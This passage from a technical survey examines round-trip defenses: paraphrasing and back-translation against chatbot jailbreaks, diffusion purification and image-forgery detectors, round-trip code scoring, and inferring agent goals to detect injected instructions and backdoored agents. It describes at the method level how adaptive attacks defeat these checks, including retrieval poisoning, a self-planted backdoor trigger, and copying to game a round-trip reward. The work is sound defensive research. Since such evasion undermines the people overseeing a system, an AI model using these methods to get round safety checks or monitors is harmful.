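Comparing answers misses attacks that fool the model both before and after the round trip. The modified TextFooler changed the same review to "Exceptionally better acted", which came back from translation as "exceptionally better performed". The classifier labeled both versions negative, and translation preserved the meaning, so there was no change in label or meaning to reveal the attack. Comparing answers also causes false alarms whenever the round trip damages a clean input enough to change the model's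 answer.

MagNet used both signs on colour photographs, while WaveGuard compares only answers. Comparing answers doesn't require regenerating the input. To defend models that answer questions about images, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, reword the question several ways, split each version into simpler questions and combine the answers. The attacked image is unchanged, so this can help only when the attack depends on the question's wording.

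### Paraphrasing a prompt before answering

Chatbots brought a different kind of attack, the jailbreak, which gets a model to help with a request it would normally refuse. In 2023 researchers automated jailbreaking with a program that searches for a string of apparent gibberish to add to the request. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, reasoned that rewording a prompt would destroy such a string. They had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt and gave the chatbot only the paraphrase. They present this form of purification as the text equivalent of MagNet's reformer and Defense-GAN.

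The table shows how often three small chatbots complied with harmful requests:

| Chatbot | Attacked | Attacked, then paraphrased | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

For Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing undid almost all of the attack's effect. It barely helped Alpaca, which complied with nearly every harmful request even without the gibberish. Paraphrasing can remove what an attacker added to a request, but the chatbot still has to refuse the request itself. Alpaca's small improvement came from cases where ChatGPT recognised a harmful request and declined to paraphrase it.

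Paraphrasing ordinary instructions lowered answer quality by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may have come from ChatGPT occasionally answering an instruction instead of rewording it. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend paraphrasing only the prompts that a separate detector flags, so that a false alarm makes the answer somewhat worse but doesn't block it.

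An adaptive attacker can work in two stages, first finding a string that defeats the chatbot and then finding an input that makes the paraphraser output that string. Jain and colleagues showed that the second stage is possible with full access to the paraphraser. They found a nonsense input that made a Llama 2 model, when told to paraphrase it, output all ten tokens (words or word fragments) of their target string. They expected this to be much harder without access to the paraphraser's parameters. Searching for adversarial text in 2023 also took five or six orders of magnitude more computation than attacking an image, and they left open whether better search methods would remove that obstacle.

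### Results on later language models

Many jailbreaks are fluent text rather than gibberish. In the PAIR attack, one language model rewrites a harmful request in plain English, often hiding it in a story or using vague terms, until another model complies. Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, translated such prompts through three non-Indo-European languages in turn and back into English. This reduced PAIR's success rate against Vicuna from 98% to 26%, and across four models it stopped about 70% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) infers a prompt from the model's response rather than translating between languages, despite its title.

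Yung and colleagues attribute the defense's effect to simpler wording. "Driving while under the influence" came back as "drunk driving", and the translated prompts had almost 20% fewer words outside a list of 3,000 common ones. The defense therefore seems to work by making requests blunter and easier for a model to recognise as harmful. The loss of detail also hurts ordinary use. GPT-4 solved 435 of 500 school maths problems as written, but only 357 after translation. The attacks were also built against undefended models and were not designed to survive translation.

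By 2026, paraphrasing still stopped attacks that did not anticipate it. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran nine jailbreak methods on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 harmful requests each. Paraphrasing cut the average success rate from 34% to 0.67%, or 3 successes in 450 attempts. On prompts without a jailbreak, however, it made both of the models they tested worse in every respect:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | With paraphrasing | Qwen3.5-4B | With paraphrasing |
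|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 2.5% | 6.5% | 3.7% | 10.4% |
| Safe requests refused | 8.0% | 33.2% | 2.4% | 18.8% |
| Answer quality | 67.9% | 35.7% | 67.3% | 28.5% |

Some of the protection against jailbreaks may come simply from the model refusing more often and answering badly. Paraphrasing also roughly tripled Llama's response time, to 41 seconds.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports a rise in harmful requests answered. When six open models each paraphrased their own prompts, five accepted more unsafe requests than before. For Llama-3.1-8B the share rose from 7.5% to 31.5%. The researchers conclude that paraphrasing often preserves harmful intent. That would explain why safety didn't improve, but not why it got worse, so the rewording probably also removes phrases that would have prompted a refusal, the opposite of what translation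 did to PAIR's prompts. Accuracy also fell, with Llama's score dropping from 81% to 64% on school maths and from 53% to 12% on health questions. Both studies used small open models, and stronger ones might paraphrase more faithfully.

Paraphrasers can also fail to paraphrase at all. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), GPT-4o responded to every text with a sentence about its training data until the researchers rewrote the instructions. The paper counts the defense as successful when the target model labels the paraphrase correctly. Researchers can check this because they have the correct label, but a working detector doesn't have it and can only check whether the model's answer changed.

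Attackers who expect a paraphrase have done much better. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) concerns attacks on systems that look up documents before answering. The attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions and wants the system to find it. Rewording users' queries typically reduced the attack's effectiveness by less than 10% across 11 datasets. When the attacker optimised the planted text against several paraphrases at once, much as EOT averages over random image transformations, the attack worked as well as before or better. The defender reworded only the query, not the planted document, which may explain why even the original attack lost so little effectiveness.

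Rewording also fails when the harmful signal is ordinary language in a place the defense doesn't check. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that a particular trigger activates. The model produces this trigger itself as a natural part of one of its answers, and once the trigger is in the conversation, the model is less likely to refuse later requests. Back-translation hardly weakened the attack because this defense checks the user's messages for manipulation.

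## Diffusion models as the regenerator, 2022–2026

Defense-GAN could return only images that its generator was able to produce. By 2022, diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, were producing more realistic and more varied images than GANs, and researchers began using them to rebuild suspicious inputs.

To train a diffusion model, one mixes each training image x with random Gaussian noise n:

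- x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · n

Here α(t) falls from 1 at t = 0 to almost 0 at t = 1, so x(1) is practically pure noise. A neural network learns to predict the noise in x(t). To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and, at each step, removes a little of the predicted noise and often adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

To rebuild an existing picture, one adds noise only up to an earlier time t* and runs the denoiser from there. The noisy image x(t*) is the intermediate, the denoiser is the regenerator, and the forward model is just the formula above. With a common noise schedule, t* = 0.1 gives roughly 0.95x + 0.32n. The broad shapes survive, but the noise obscures much of the fine detail, and the denoiser generates plausible detail in its place.

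### DiffPure and DiffDefense

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used this round trip as a purifier called DiffPure, which gives the rebuilt image to an ordinary classifier. They proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images, q, closer to that of clean images, p:

- ∂/∂t KL(p(t) ‖ q(t)) ≤ 0

The theorem compares whole collections of clean and attacked images. It doesn't show that the two collections are close at time t*, or that the denoiser will restore any particular attacked image correctly. Nie and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the rebuilt image can be from the clean one, and this limit grows with t*. The noise has to be strong enough to remove the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the object in the picture.

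On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable classifier trained on attacked images without extra data. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, DiffPure kept 41% to 44% with a budget of 4/255. Randomness seemed to matter a great deal, because a version that added no new noise while denoising kept only 39.86% on CIFAR-10.

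*DiffDefense* (Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo, 2023) applies Defense-GAN's method of searching for a starting point to a diffusion model. The system looks for the noise from which the model generates the image closest to the input, then classifies that image. It needed five search steps, compared with up to 200 for Defense-GAN, and took 0.28 seconds per image. On MNIST digits, accuracy was 95.94% under PGD and 89.95% under the fast gradient sign method.

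Silva and colleagues also found that attacked images were harder to rebuild than clean ones. Used as a detection score, the reconstruction error had an area under the curve of 0.99 or more for five attacks. They built the attacks to fool the classifier or a stand-in for it, and none was designed to evade the detector by keeping the reconstruction error low. At least three of the five also had a perturbation budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs, and changes that large are probably easier to notice in a reconstruction. The 0.99 figure excludes two other attacks, which look for small perturbations and for which the paper plots separate curves. The experiments covered only MNIST and a similar set of handwritten Japanese characters.

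### Computing the gradients properly

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with knowledge of the defense and averaged over its randomness with EOT. To calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's answer, an attacker normally stores every intermediate result of the denoising, which may take dozens of steps or more. Because this requires so much memory, they used the adjoint method, which needs very little and recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. The result is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how closely a numerical solver follows the equation. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients among the reasons earlier attacks failed against diffusion purifiers.

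Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, avoided the solver. They replaced the long denoising process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and calculated gradients directly through it. They also found that PGD with EOT lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 63.60% under AutoAttack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computes exact gradients by storing some intermediate results and recalculating the rest when needed.

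Even with exact gradients, a test can undercount successful attacks. Most researchers had rebuilt each finished attack image once and checked the classifier's answer. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that this understates the risk, because an attacker can resubmit the same image until one of the random rebuilds fools the classifier.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then found errors in the existing programs for computing exact gradients, including Wang and colleagues' own. In some, rounding made the denoiser run at slightly different timesteps in the gradient calculation than in the purification. Others averaged over too few random draws. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for DiffPure and for GDMP, a purifier that uses the input to guide the denoising. In the last two rows, an attack succeeds if any of ten rebuilds fools the classifier,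 and the earlier figures come from Wang and colleagues.

| Re-evaluation | Purifier | Earlier figure | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim | GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | DiffPure | 70.6% | 56.0% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | GDMP | 90.1% | 41.0% |
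| Kassis and colleagues | DiffPure | 36.9% | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | GDMP | 31.1% | 7.0% |

The rows come from different classifiers and attack settings, so results should be compared within each row. In every row, the purifier stayed the same and its reported robustness fell because the evaluation improved.

The most extreme case was MimicDiffusion, which generates a picture from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the process. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. According to Kassis and colleagues, the paper's gradient calculation left out the steering, and so missed the input's only effect on the result. When they included it, accuracy fell to 2.73%, counting an input as correct only if all 128 rebuilds of it were classified correctly.

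Kassis and colleagues also explain why the denoiser doesn't protect the classifier. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attacker can follow the gradient through it and steer it towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The argument for purification depends on the denoiser always moving an image towards natural ones, which isn't true under this attack.

As a partial remedy, they proposed rebuilding each input several times and taking a majority vote. This raised DiffPure's accuracy from 17.2% to 39.5% against the same kind of attack. They then beat the vote with a different attack, which spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. Noise hides abrupt differences between pixels much better than gradual ones, as Chu and colleagues had found with CycleGAN's maps. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy was about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with voting. The attack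 limits the LPIPS distance between the original and altered images rather than the change to each pixel. LPIPS compares two images' activations inside an image classifier, and it tracks human judgements of likeness fairly well.

### More noise, and pages instead of photographs

Adding more noise is the obvious response. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise in both directions, with a correction that keeps the result close to the original image. In *ADBM* (2024), robustness kept rising as the noise increased, while accuracy on clean images kept falling.

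The same trade-off appears in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tests purifiers placed in front of an AI agent that reads web pages. The agent had to pick one of five products on a shop page, and the attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change that left the product recognizable. The main purifier lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 points, and a version with more noise lowered it by 5.3.

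| Defense | Accuracy, attacker unaware of it | Accuracy, attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The 80.8% is encouraging, but Lin and colleagues describe the last column's diffusion-purifier figures as upper bounds. They tested 60 pages, and their attack averaged over only two random draws per step, whereas Kassis and colleagues used up to 128. DiffPure's measured robustness fell when attackers used better gradients, so I don't expect the 80.8% to hold.

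Existing purifiers also shrink each image to the diffusion model's resolution, which ruins small print. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking lowered accuracy by 35.7 points, compared with 4.0 points when the purifier worked on full-size tiles.

Diffusion purifiers for text have held up better, perhaps only because nobody has attacked them seriously. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken either of the two main text purifiers.

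### When a good reconstruction means a fake

Detectors of AI-generated images make the same comparison but flag an image when its reconstruction is close to the original. Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are latent diffusion models, which save computation by adding and removing noise in an autoencoder's compressed code. The autoencoder's decoder D then turns the finished code into a picture. Because the picture is an output of D, the encoder E can usually produce a code from which D reproduces it closely. A camera photograph may not match any output of D as closely, and it tends to lose fine detail on the round trip.

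Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, turned this into a detector that needs no training. Its score is

- Δ(x) = minᵢ d(x, Dᵢ(Eᵢ(x)))

where i runs over the autoencoders of several known generators and d is LPIPS. A low score means that at least one autoencoder rebuilds the image unusually well, so the detector flags it as generated. For Defense-GAN, an input that the generator could reproduce exactly was the one that got through. Here it is the one that gets caught.

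Ricker and colleagues tested 1,000 real images and 1,000 from each of seven generators. At a false positive rate of 5%, AEROBLADE detected between 96.3% and 99.9% of each generator's images. It worked on images from Midjourney, a commercial service whose autoencoder is not public, because Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder rebuilt them almost as well as it rebuilt Stable Diffusion 2's own images. Simple generated images such as logos are harder to detect, since an autoencoder also rebuilds plain areas of real images accurately. Compression, blur and noise reduced AEROBLADE's performance.

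A hidden difference in the data can make this kind of detector look better than it is. DIRE, an earlier system, runs an image all the way to noise and back, then trains a classifier on the differences between the original and the reconstruction. When Ricker and colleagues ran the published version, it labelled almost everything as generated. They suspect that its designers had saved the differences for real images as JPEGs and those for generated images in a lossless format, so the classifier had learned to recognise the compression.

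### Raising the error

Two of AEROBLADE's designers later attacked it themselves. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, start from the position of a forger who has generated a picture and wants it to pass as real. With an open generator, the forger already has the autoencoder that the detector would ideally use. A small perturbation δ can then make the picture harder to rebuild. They tried two attacks, each maximising a different quantity:

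- Latent attack: ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖₂
- Pixel attack: d(x + δ, D(E(x + δ)))

The latent attack pushes the image's latent code as far as possible from its original value, to try to make the decoder handle it badly. The pixel attack raises the reconstruction error directly. Both take 20 steps of PGD without using the detector's program or threshold.

The test set had 100 real photographs and 100 images from each of three generators: Midjourney v5, Flux.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Demchenko and colleagues ran the same attacked images through three detectors. AEROBLADE was one. HFI subtracts the reconstruction error of a slightly blurred copy, so that plain backgrounds count for less:

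- d(x, D(E(x))) − d(b(x), D(E(b(x)))), where b is the blur

RDD builds on HFI and also compares the image with a rotated copy, because rotation makes generated images harder to rebuild but has little effect on real ones. Each detector used the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, separately and together.

At a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, half the usual budget or less, the area under the curve had generally fallen to 0.5 or below for all three detectors and all three generators. Below 0.5, the detector usually scores an attacked fake as more genuine than a real photograph. RDD held up slightly better than HFI, and HFI better than AEROBLADE.

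The attack also worked when the forger targeted one autoencoder and the detector used another, though detectors that used only Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder kept more of their accuracy. The forger also doesn't need to know the detector's exact distance measure. The pixel attack was considerably weaker when it used the average squared difference between pixels instead of LPIPS, but it still worked against AEROBLADE and most versions of the other two.

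Images on the internet have usually been altered, so Demchenko and colleagues compressed and blurred both the attacked fakes and the real photographs. Light JPEG compression, at quality 90, disrupted the perturbations and helped the detectors a little. Heavier compression weakened the detectors more than the attack, and blur had a similar effect. The fakes still generally evaded detection.

The paper calls the perturbations imperceptible, which is a slight overstatement. At 3/255, the latent attack moved images by an LPIPS distance of about 0.24 and the stronger pixel attack by about 0.38. Kassis and colleagues set their limit for an unnoticeable change at 0.05, although the two teams may not have calculated LPIPS in the same way. Demchenko and colleagues themselves concede that the pixel attack becomes more apparent. They also used few images.

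### One number to move

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked AEROBLADE, DIRE and LaRE², the last of which measures how well a diffusion model predicts noise added to an image's code. They used 5,000 real images and 5,000 generated ones for each of four generators, and tried to make fakes pass as real and real photographs pass as fake. When they had full access and a budget of 8/255, both attacks worked, and accuracy fell to nearly 0%. The second attack could help someone discredit a genuine picture.

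Attacks built against one detector also disabled the others, even when the target detector had been trained on images from a different generator. Accuracy fell to about 50% because the target detector put every image into the same class. If that class is "generated", the forger's fakes still don't pass, but the detector can no longer distinguish them from real images.

These checks all reduce an image to a reconstruction error, so an attacker can evade them by changing that error. Someone attacking DiffDefense's detector would have to lower the error while also fooling a classifier. A forger who wants a generated image to pass as real has to raise it, which is easier because there is no other model to fool and almost any disturbance that spoils the reconstruction will do. Running several such detectors adds little protection, because a perturbation that makes an image hard to rebuild raises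 all their scores. The defender cannot flag high errors as well, because real photographs have high errors.

A second measurement that moves in the opposite direction might help. The full version of RDD includes a score for how well the generator's denoiser handles the image's code. This score was nearly useless on clean Midjourney images but became more informative as the perturbation grew. Adding it made the latent attack much less effective, but it helped far less against the pixel attack. Demchenko and colleagues did not try attacking both scores at once, and they leave effective defenses to future work.

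Jiang and colleagues tried purifying images before detection, but this made detection less accurate. The denoiser replaces an image's fine detail with its own, which removes the difference that the detector measures. Even without an attack, purification reduced accuracy to between 51% and 63%.

They also trained the detectors on attacked images. This did not help DIRE, which stayed at 0% to 3.4% under attack. LaRE² reached 23% to 39% on three generators and 90.3% on the fourth, FLUX, where it also kept 98.1% on clean images. Jiang and colleagues explain the difference by the small size of the reconstruction error that separates real images from generated ones. In DIRE, an attack typically changed this error by about 90%. On FLUX images, the attack disturbed LaRE²'s measurements much less, which left the classifier a usable signal to learn from.

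## Working back from a model's output to the request, 2024–2026

Paraphrasing and translation start from the prompt, which the attacker wrote. In 2024, researchers instead started from the chatbot's answer and tried to work out what request could have led to it. Others have used the same idea to test how well models describe code, and to check whether an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, did what its user asked.

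### Guessing the request from the answer

A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, but the answer it produces usually has no disguise. Anyone who reads a plan for stealing from a charity can guess what the user wanted. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Yihan Wang, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues built a defense on this difference. It handles a prompt x as follows:

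1. The chatbot F writes an answer t. If t is a refusal, the user gets a standard refusal message.
2. A second language model G, which sees only t, guesses the request x′ behind it. If several requests would fit, its instructions are to give the most harmful one.
3. The chatbot responds to x′.
4. If it refuses x′, the user gets the standard refusal. Otherwise the user gets the original answer t.

The defense checks whether the chatbot complied with x but refuses x′. It doesn't compare the wording of the two, which would be of little use when the jailbreak is a long story and the guess is one short sentence. Like paraphrasing, the defense works only if the chatbot refuses harmful requests when they are stated plainly.

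Wang, Shi and colleagues expected the answer to be harder to manipulate than the prompt because the attacker writes the prompt directly but influences the answer only through the chatbot. The attacker also needs a useful answer, which tends to reveal the request. An exception is an answer in cipher, which the attacker can decode but G may be unable to. The researchers list such attacks as a weakness.

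A simpler defense is to ask the chatbot to rate how harmful its own answer is. Against PAIR's plain-English jailbreaks, this protected Vicuna in 32% of cases, while guessing the request from the answer protected it in 94%. Chatbots are trained to refuse requests, but not necessarily to grade answers. Vicuna and Llama-2 rated most harmless material as unethical or illegal, so the researchers had to count only the maximum rating as a warning.

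### The likelihood filter

Sometimes G guesses badly. If it reads a harmless answer and guesses a harmful request, the chatbot will refuse the guess and the user will get a needless refusal. The defense therefore checks whether the guess could plausibly have produced the answer, by computing

- ℓ = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x′, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the chatbot assigns to each token tᵢ of the answer when its prompt is x′, and the sum runs over the first 150 tokens. If ℓ is below −2 (a typical probability of about 0.14 per token), the defense discards the guess and returns the original answer.

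Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade Vicuna's answers to 80 ordinary prompts out of 10. Vicuna scored 6.80 without the defense and 6.11 with the defense but no filter. Adding the filter raised the score to 6.34, recovering about a third of the loss, without weakening the protection against PAIR. A stricter threshold of −1 raised the score to 6.40 but reduced the defense success rate from 94% to 90%.

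Attackers could also exploit the filter. It lets an answer through when the guessed request matches it poorly, so an attacker could bypass the check by getting the model to begin its answer in a way that no plain request would explain.

### Results against informed and uninformed attackers

The main experiments used 50 harmful requests. The table gives defense success rates against PAIR, first when the attacker built the prompts against the undefended chatbot and then when the attacker could query the defended one.

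| Chatbot | No defense | Defended, attacker unaware | Defended, attacker can query it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 8% | 94% | 56% |
| Llama-2-13B | 64% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 88% | 76% |

For Vicuna, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 6% to 44% once the attacker could see how the whole system responded. The defense still did much better than paraphrasing, which let 96% of attacks through under the same conditions. Llama-2's protection weakened only slightly, perhaps because the model had more safety training to begin with.

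These figures probably overstate how well the defense works. A GPT-4 judge rated each response from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and any score below 10 counted as a success for the defender. The attacker was also weak. It used Vicuna-13B to write its prompts, in 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each, so it had about 60 tries per request.

The other attacks, which did not adapt to the defense, included a gradient-guided search that produces gibberish, a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts, a set of ready-made persuasive prompts, and fixed templates. The defense stopped 96% to 100% of the first two kinds, but only 70% of the persuasive prompts on GPT-3.5. The two search methods need to know how probable a chosen output is, and Wang, Shi and colleagues point out that this is hard to define for a system with several stages. The image purifiers of 2018 had looked strong for a similar reason,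 until attackers found substitutes for the gradients they couldn't compute. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defenses against jailbreaks and similar attacks, and that most of these defenses had been tested only against weak or fixed attacks.

On ordinary prompts, the method slightly lowered the other two chatbots' scores for answer quality, from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5 and from 7.36 to 7.26 for Llama-2. It had a larger effect on speed, because the chatbot has to respond twice. Vicuna's average time on ordinary prompts rose from 42 to 87 seconds, though stopping the second response after 20 tokens, usually enough to recognise a refusal, reduced it to 50. Researchers still used the method as a point of comparison in late 2025, for example in *Prefix Probing* (2025).

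### Describing code and writing it again

A comparator has to judge whether two pieces of prose mean the same thing, but two versions of code can be compared more objectively by running them. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) used this test to measure how well language models program, without paying people to write test questions.

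They remove a stretch of code x from a file and have a model describe it in a sentence. The same model then sees the rest of the file, with the description in the gap, and writes the missing code. The score is

- RTC(x) = E[S(x, x′)], with t drawn from F(x) and x′ drawn from G(t)

S is 1 if the file still passes all its unit tests (small programs that check for expected results) and 0 if it fails any. E is the average over random draws. Allamanis and colleagues drew three descriptions of each stretch of code and one new version of the code from each description.

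In one example, the code kept a running count of recently seen items. The first description left out the condition that the code should act only when its list was full, the second got everything important right, and the third was wrong. The model followed each description, so only the code generated from the second passed the tests, for a score of one third.

A good score doesn't always mean that the description helped, because the missing code may be obvious from its surroundings. The researchers therefore repeated the second step with an empty description ε, which said only "TODO: Implement.", and subtracted the result:

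- L(x) = RTC(x) − E[S(x, x′)], with x′ now drawn from G(ε)

The forward lift, L, is the round-trip score minus a baseline, the score the regenerator gets without the description. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, the weakest model had a round-trip score of 8.3% but a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions contributed nothing. The strongest scored 40.2% with a lift of 30.4 points. Most of the checks in earlier sections had no baseline of this kind, and without one, any intermediate will look good if the regenerator can guess the input without it.

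Across seven models, the round-trip score had a correlation of 0.96 with the usual score on both HumanEval and ARCADE, a set of data-science problems. Larger models tend to do better at everything, but the correlation remained strong among three models of the same size. The correlation is less surprising than it looks because the usual score measures how well a model turns a description into code, which is also the second half of the round trip. A score that ranks models correctly on average may still be unreliable for judging whether a particular description is true, which is a detector's task.

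The method's main advantage is that it works on code that nobody has written questions for. Allamanis and colleagues applied it to 5,961 stretches of code from 58 open-source projects and found that scores varied widely between projects, which the standard benchmarks had not revealed. The method can also be fairer than comparing a model's description with a human one. In one case, a reviewer's comment was about whether a program had finished, but the edit that followed replaced the name "localhost" with a numeric address. The model's three descriptions all mentioned the address, and each led to an exact reproduction of the edit, yet they scored almost zero for similarity to the comment.

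Unit tests are an imperfect comparator, though. Before the experiment, the researchers discarded every stretch of code that they could delete without changing any test result. This removed about 40% of the candidates, even though the tests were supposed to cover all of them. The tests could presumably also miss smaller changes in the code that remained.

### Descriptions that copy

A model can get a perfect round-trip score by repeating the code instead of describing it as instructed. The second step then copies the code back. Allamanis and colleagues think this is unlikely in ordinary models, but warn that it could arise naturally if someone trained a model to maximise the score.

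Copying differs from the private codes in CycleGAN's maps because a copy is legible and contains nothing false, but it doesn't describe the code or show that the model understood it. The forward lift doesn't expose copying either, since a copy helps the regenerator as much as any text could. The researchers limited descriptions to 128 characters so that wordy models would have no advantage, which also makes copying harder. But the stretches of code were between 32 and 384 characters long, so the shorter ones would have fitted in full. Some descriptions came close to copying, going through the code operation by operation without saying what it was for, more often when the stretch was short.

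*Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a round-trip score to train a model that answers questions by searching the web. A second, frozen model reads the record of the search and reconstructs the question, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and reconstructed questions. The hope is that a search that found the right evidence will reveal the question. But search queries and final answers often repeat the question, so the second model could copy it from the record of a useless search. The researchers therefore removed the final answer from the record and replaced names in the queries with labels such as "[LOC]" for a place.

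They trained the search model with different versions of the record and measured its average accuracy on seven sets of questions:

| What the second model saw | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Queries, search results and final answer | 56.1% |
| Queries and search results | 54.5% |
| Search results only | 58.4% |
| Queries with names masked, and search results | 60.6% |

An and colleagues conclude that both the final answer and the unmasked queries gave the model a shortcut. The figures support this for the queries but not for the answer, since removing only the answer made the result slightly worse. The full method did about as well as training with the correct answers, which reached 60.1%.

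Masking names doesn't fully prevent copying. In one of the paper's examples of a high-reward search, the first query is about which of two scientists lived longer. It repeats the user's question word for word, with labels in place of the two names, and both names then appear in the search results. The search found the right evidence, but its first query contained the whole structure of the question.

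Freezing the second model stops the two from gradually developing new shared meanings for words. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models for chemistry on round-trip consistency, also freezes the model that works backwards. It does not establish what would happen if both models learned together.

### Can actions reveal the instruction?

An agent may book a flight or edit a database with nobody watching each step. A round-trip check could help an overseer tell whether the agent followed the user's instruction or one from elsewhere, such as a malicious web page. The check would infer an instruction from the agent's actions and compare it with the user's. The first difficulty is that even an accurate record of those actions often fits several instructions.

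Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, using recordings of people using websites and Android phones. Two people who had not seen the original tasks watched 50 recordings of each kind and wrote down what they thought each task was. A description counted as a full match if completing the described task would always complete the original task, and vice versa. It was a partial match if this held in only one direction, as with "buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" and "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh".

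| | Full match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, websites | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| People, Android | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-4, websites | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| GPT-4, Android | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, websites | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Android | 57% | 26% | 17% |

A check that required a full match would therefore flag at least a fifth of honest sessions, even if a person inferred the task. Accepting partial matches would reduce false alarms to 2–7%, but would also let through an important kind of attack. For example, a manipulated agent might buy the ticket and then send the user's card details to a stranger. The inferred task, "buy a ticket and send the card details", includes everything the user asked for, so it counts as a partial match.

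Flagging only inferred tasks that go beyond the instruction would also flag honest agents, which often go beyond their instructions because users leave details open. When someone asks for a restaurant and gets a particular sushi bar, the record doesn't show whether the user or the agent chose it. Other instructions leave no trace in the record. If the task was to turn on the Wi-Fi and it was already on, an observer sees only someone opening the settings. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to delete all emails from a sender who had sent none.

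Newer methods recover more of the request. Cohen and colleagues had a small model summarise each step and then infer the task from the summaries. On websites, 81% of the facts in its inferred tasks were correct, and it recovered 75% of the facts in the true ones. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) inferred requests from an agent's calls to software tools, along with the tools' documentation and results. Other language models judged that the inferred request matched the real one in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on which model made the inference. Tool calls may be easier to interpret than clicks because they often contain details copied from the request. The judges also only had to decide whether the two requests broadly agreed, a looser standard than a full match.

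### A test on agents with backdoors

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests round-trip detection on agents into which an attacker has trained a backdoor. In a database task, for example, the trigger word "update" makes the agent delete rows as well as update them.

The agents write down a thought before each action, and the defense, called ReAgent, uses these thoughts in two checks. At every step, it checks whether the action fits the thought. After the task is over, it reconstructs the instruction from all the thoughts and checks whether the result agrees with the user's instruction. The suspected agent does the reconstruction and both comparisons itself.

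Li and colleagues argue that the attacker risks detection either way, because a backdoor that affects only the actions produces actions that do not fit the thoughts, while one that also affects the thoughts makes the harmful goal appear in the reconstructed instruction. The table shows results for both kinds of backdoor with both checks running, and each range covers three language models.

| Task | Actions only: undetected | Actions only: false positives | Thoughts and actions: undetected | Thoughts and actions: false positives |
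|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 2–33% | 5–10% | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Operating system | 24–47% | 3–6% | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| Online shop | 10–48% | 12–22% | 12–37% | 16–24% |

With GPT-4o, a stronger model, the defense missed 12% of attacks in the operating-system task and had a false positive rate of 6%. The other defenses in the comparison missed far more attacks, but false positive rates like these would still burden an agent that is rarely attacked.

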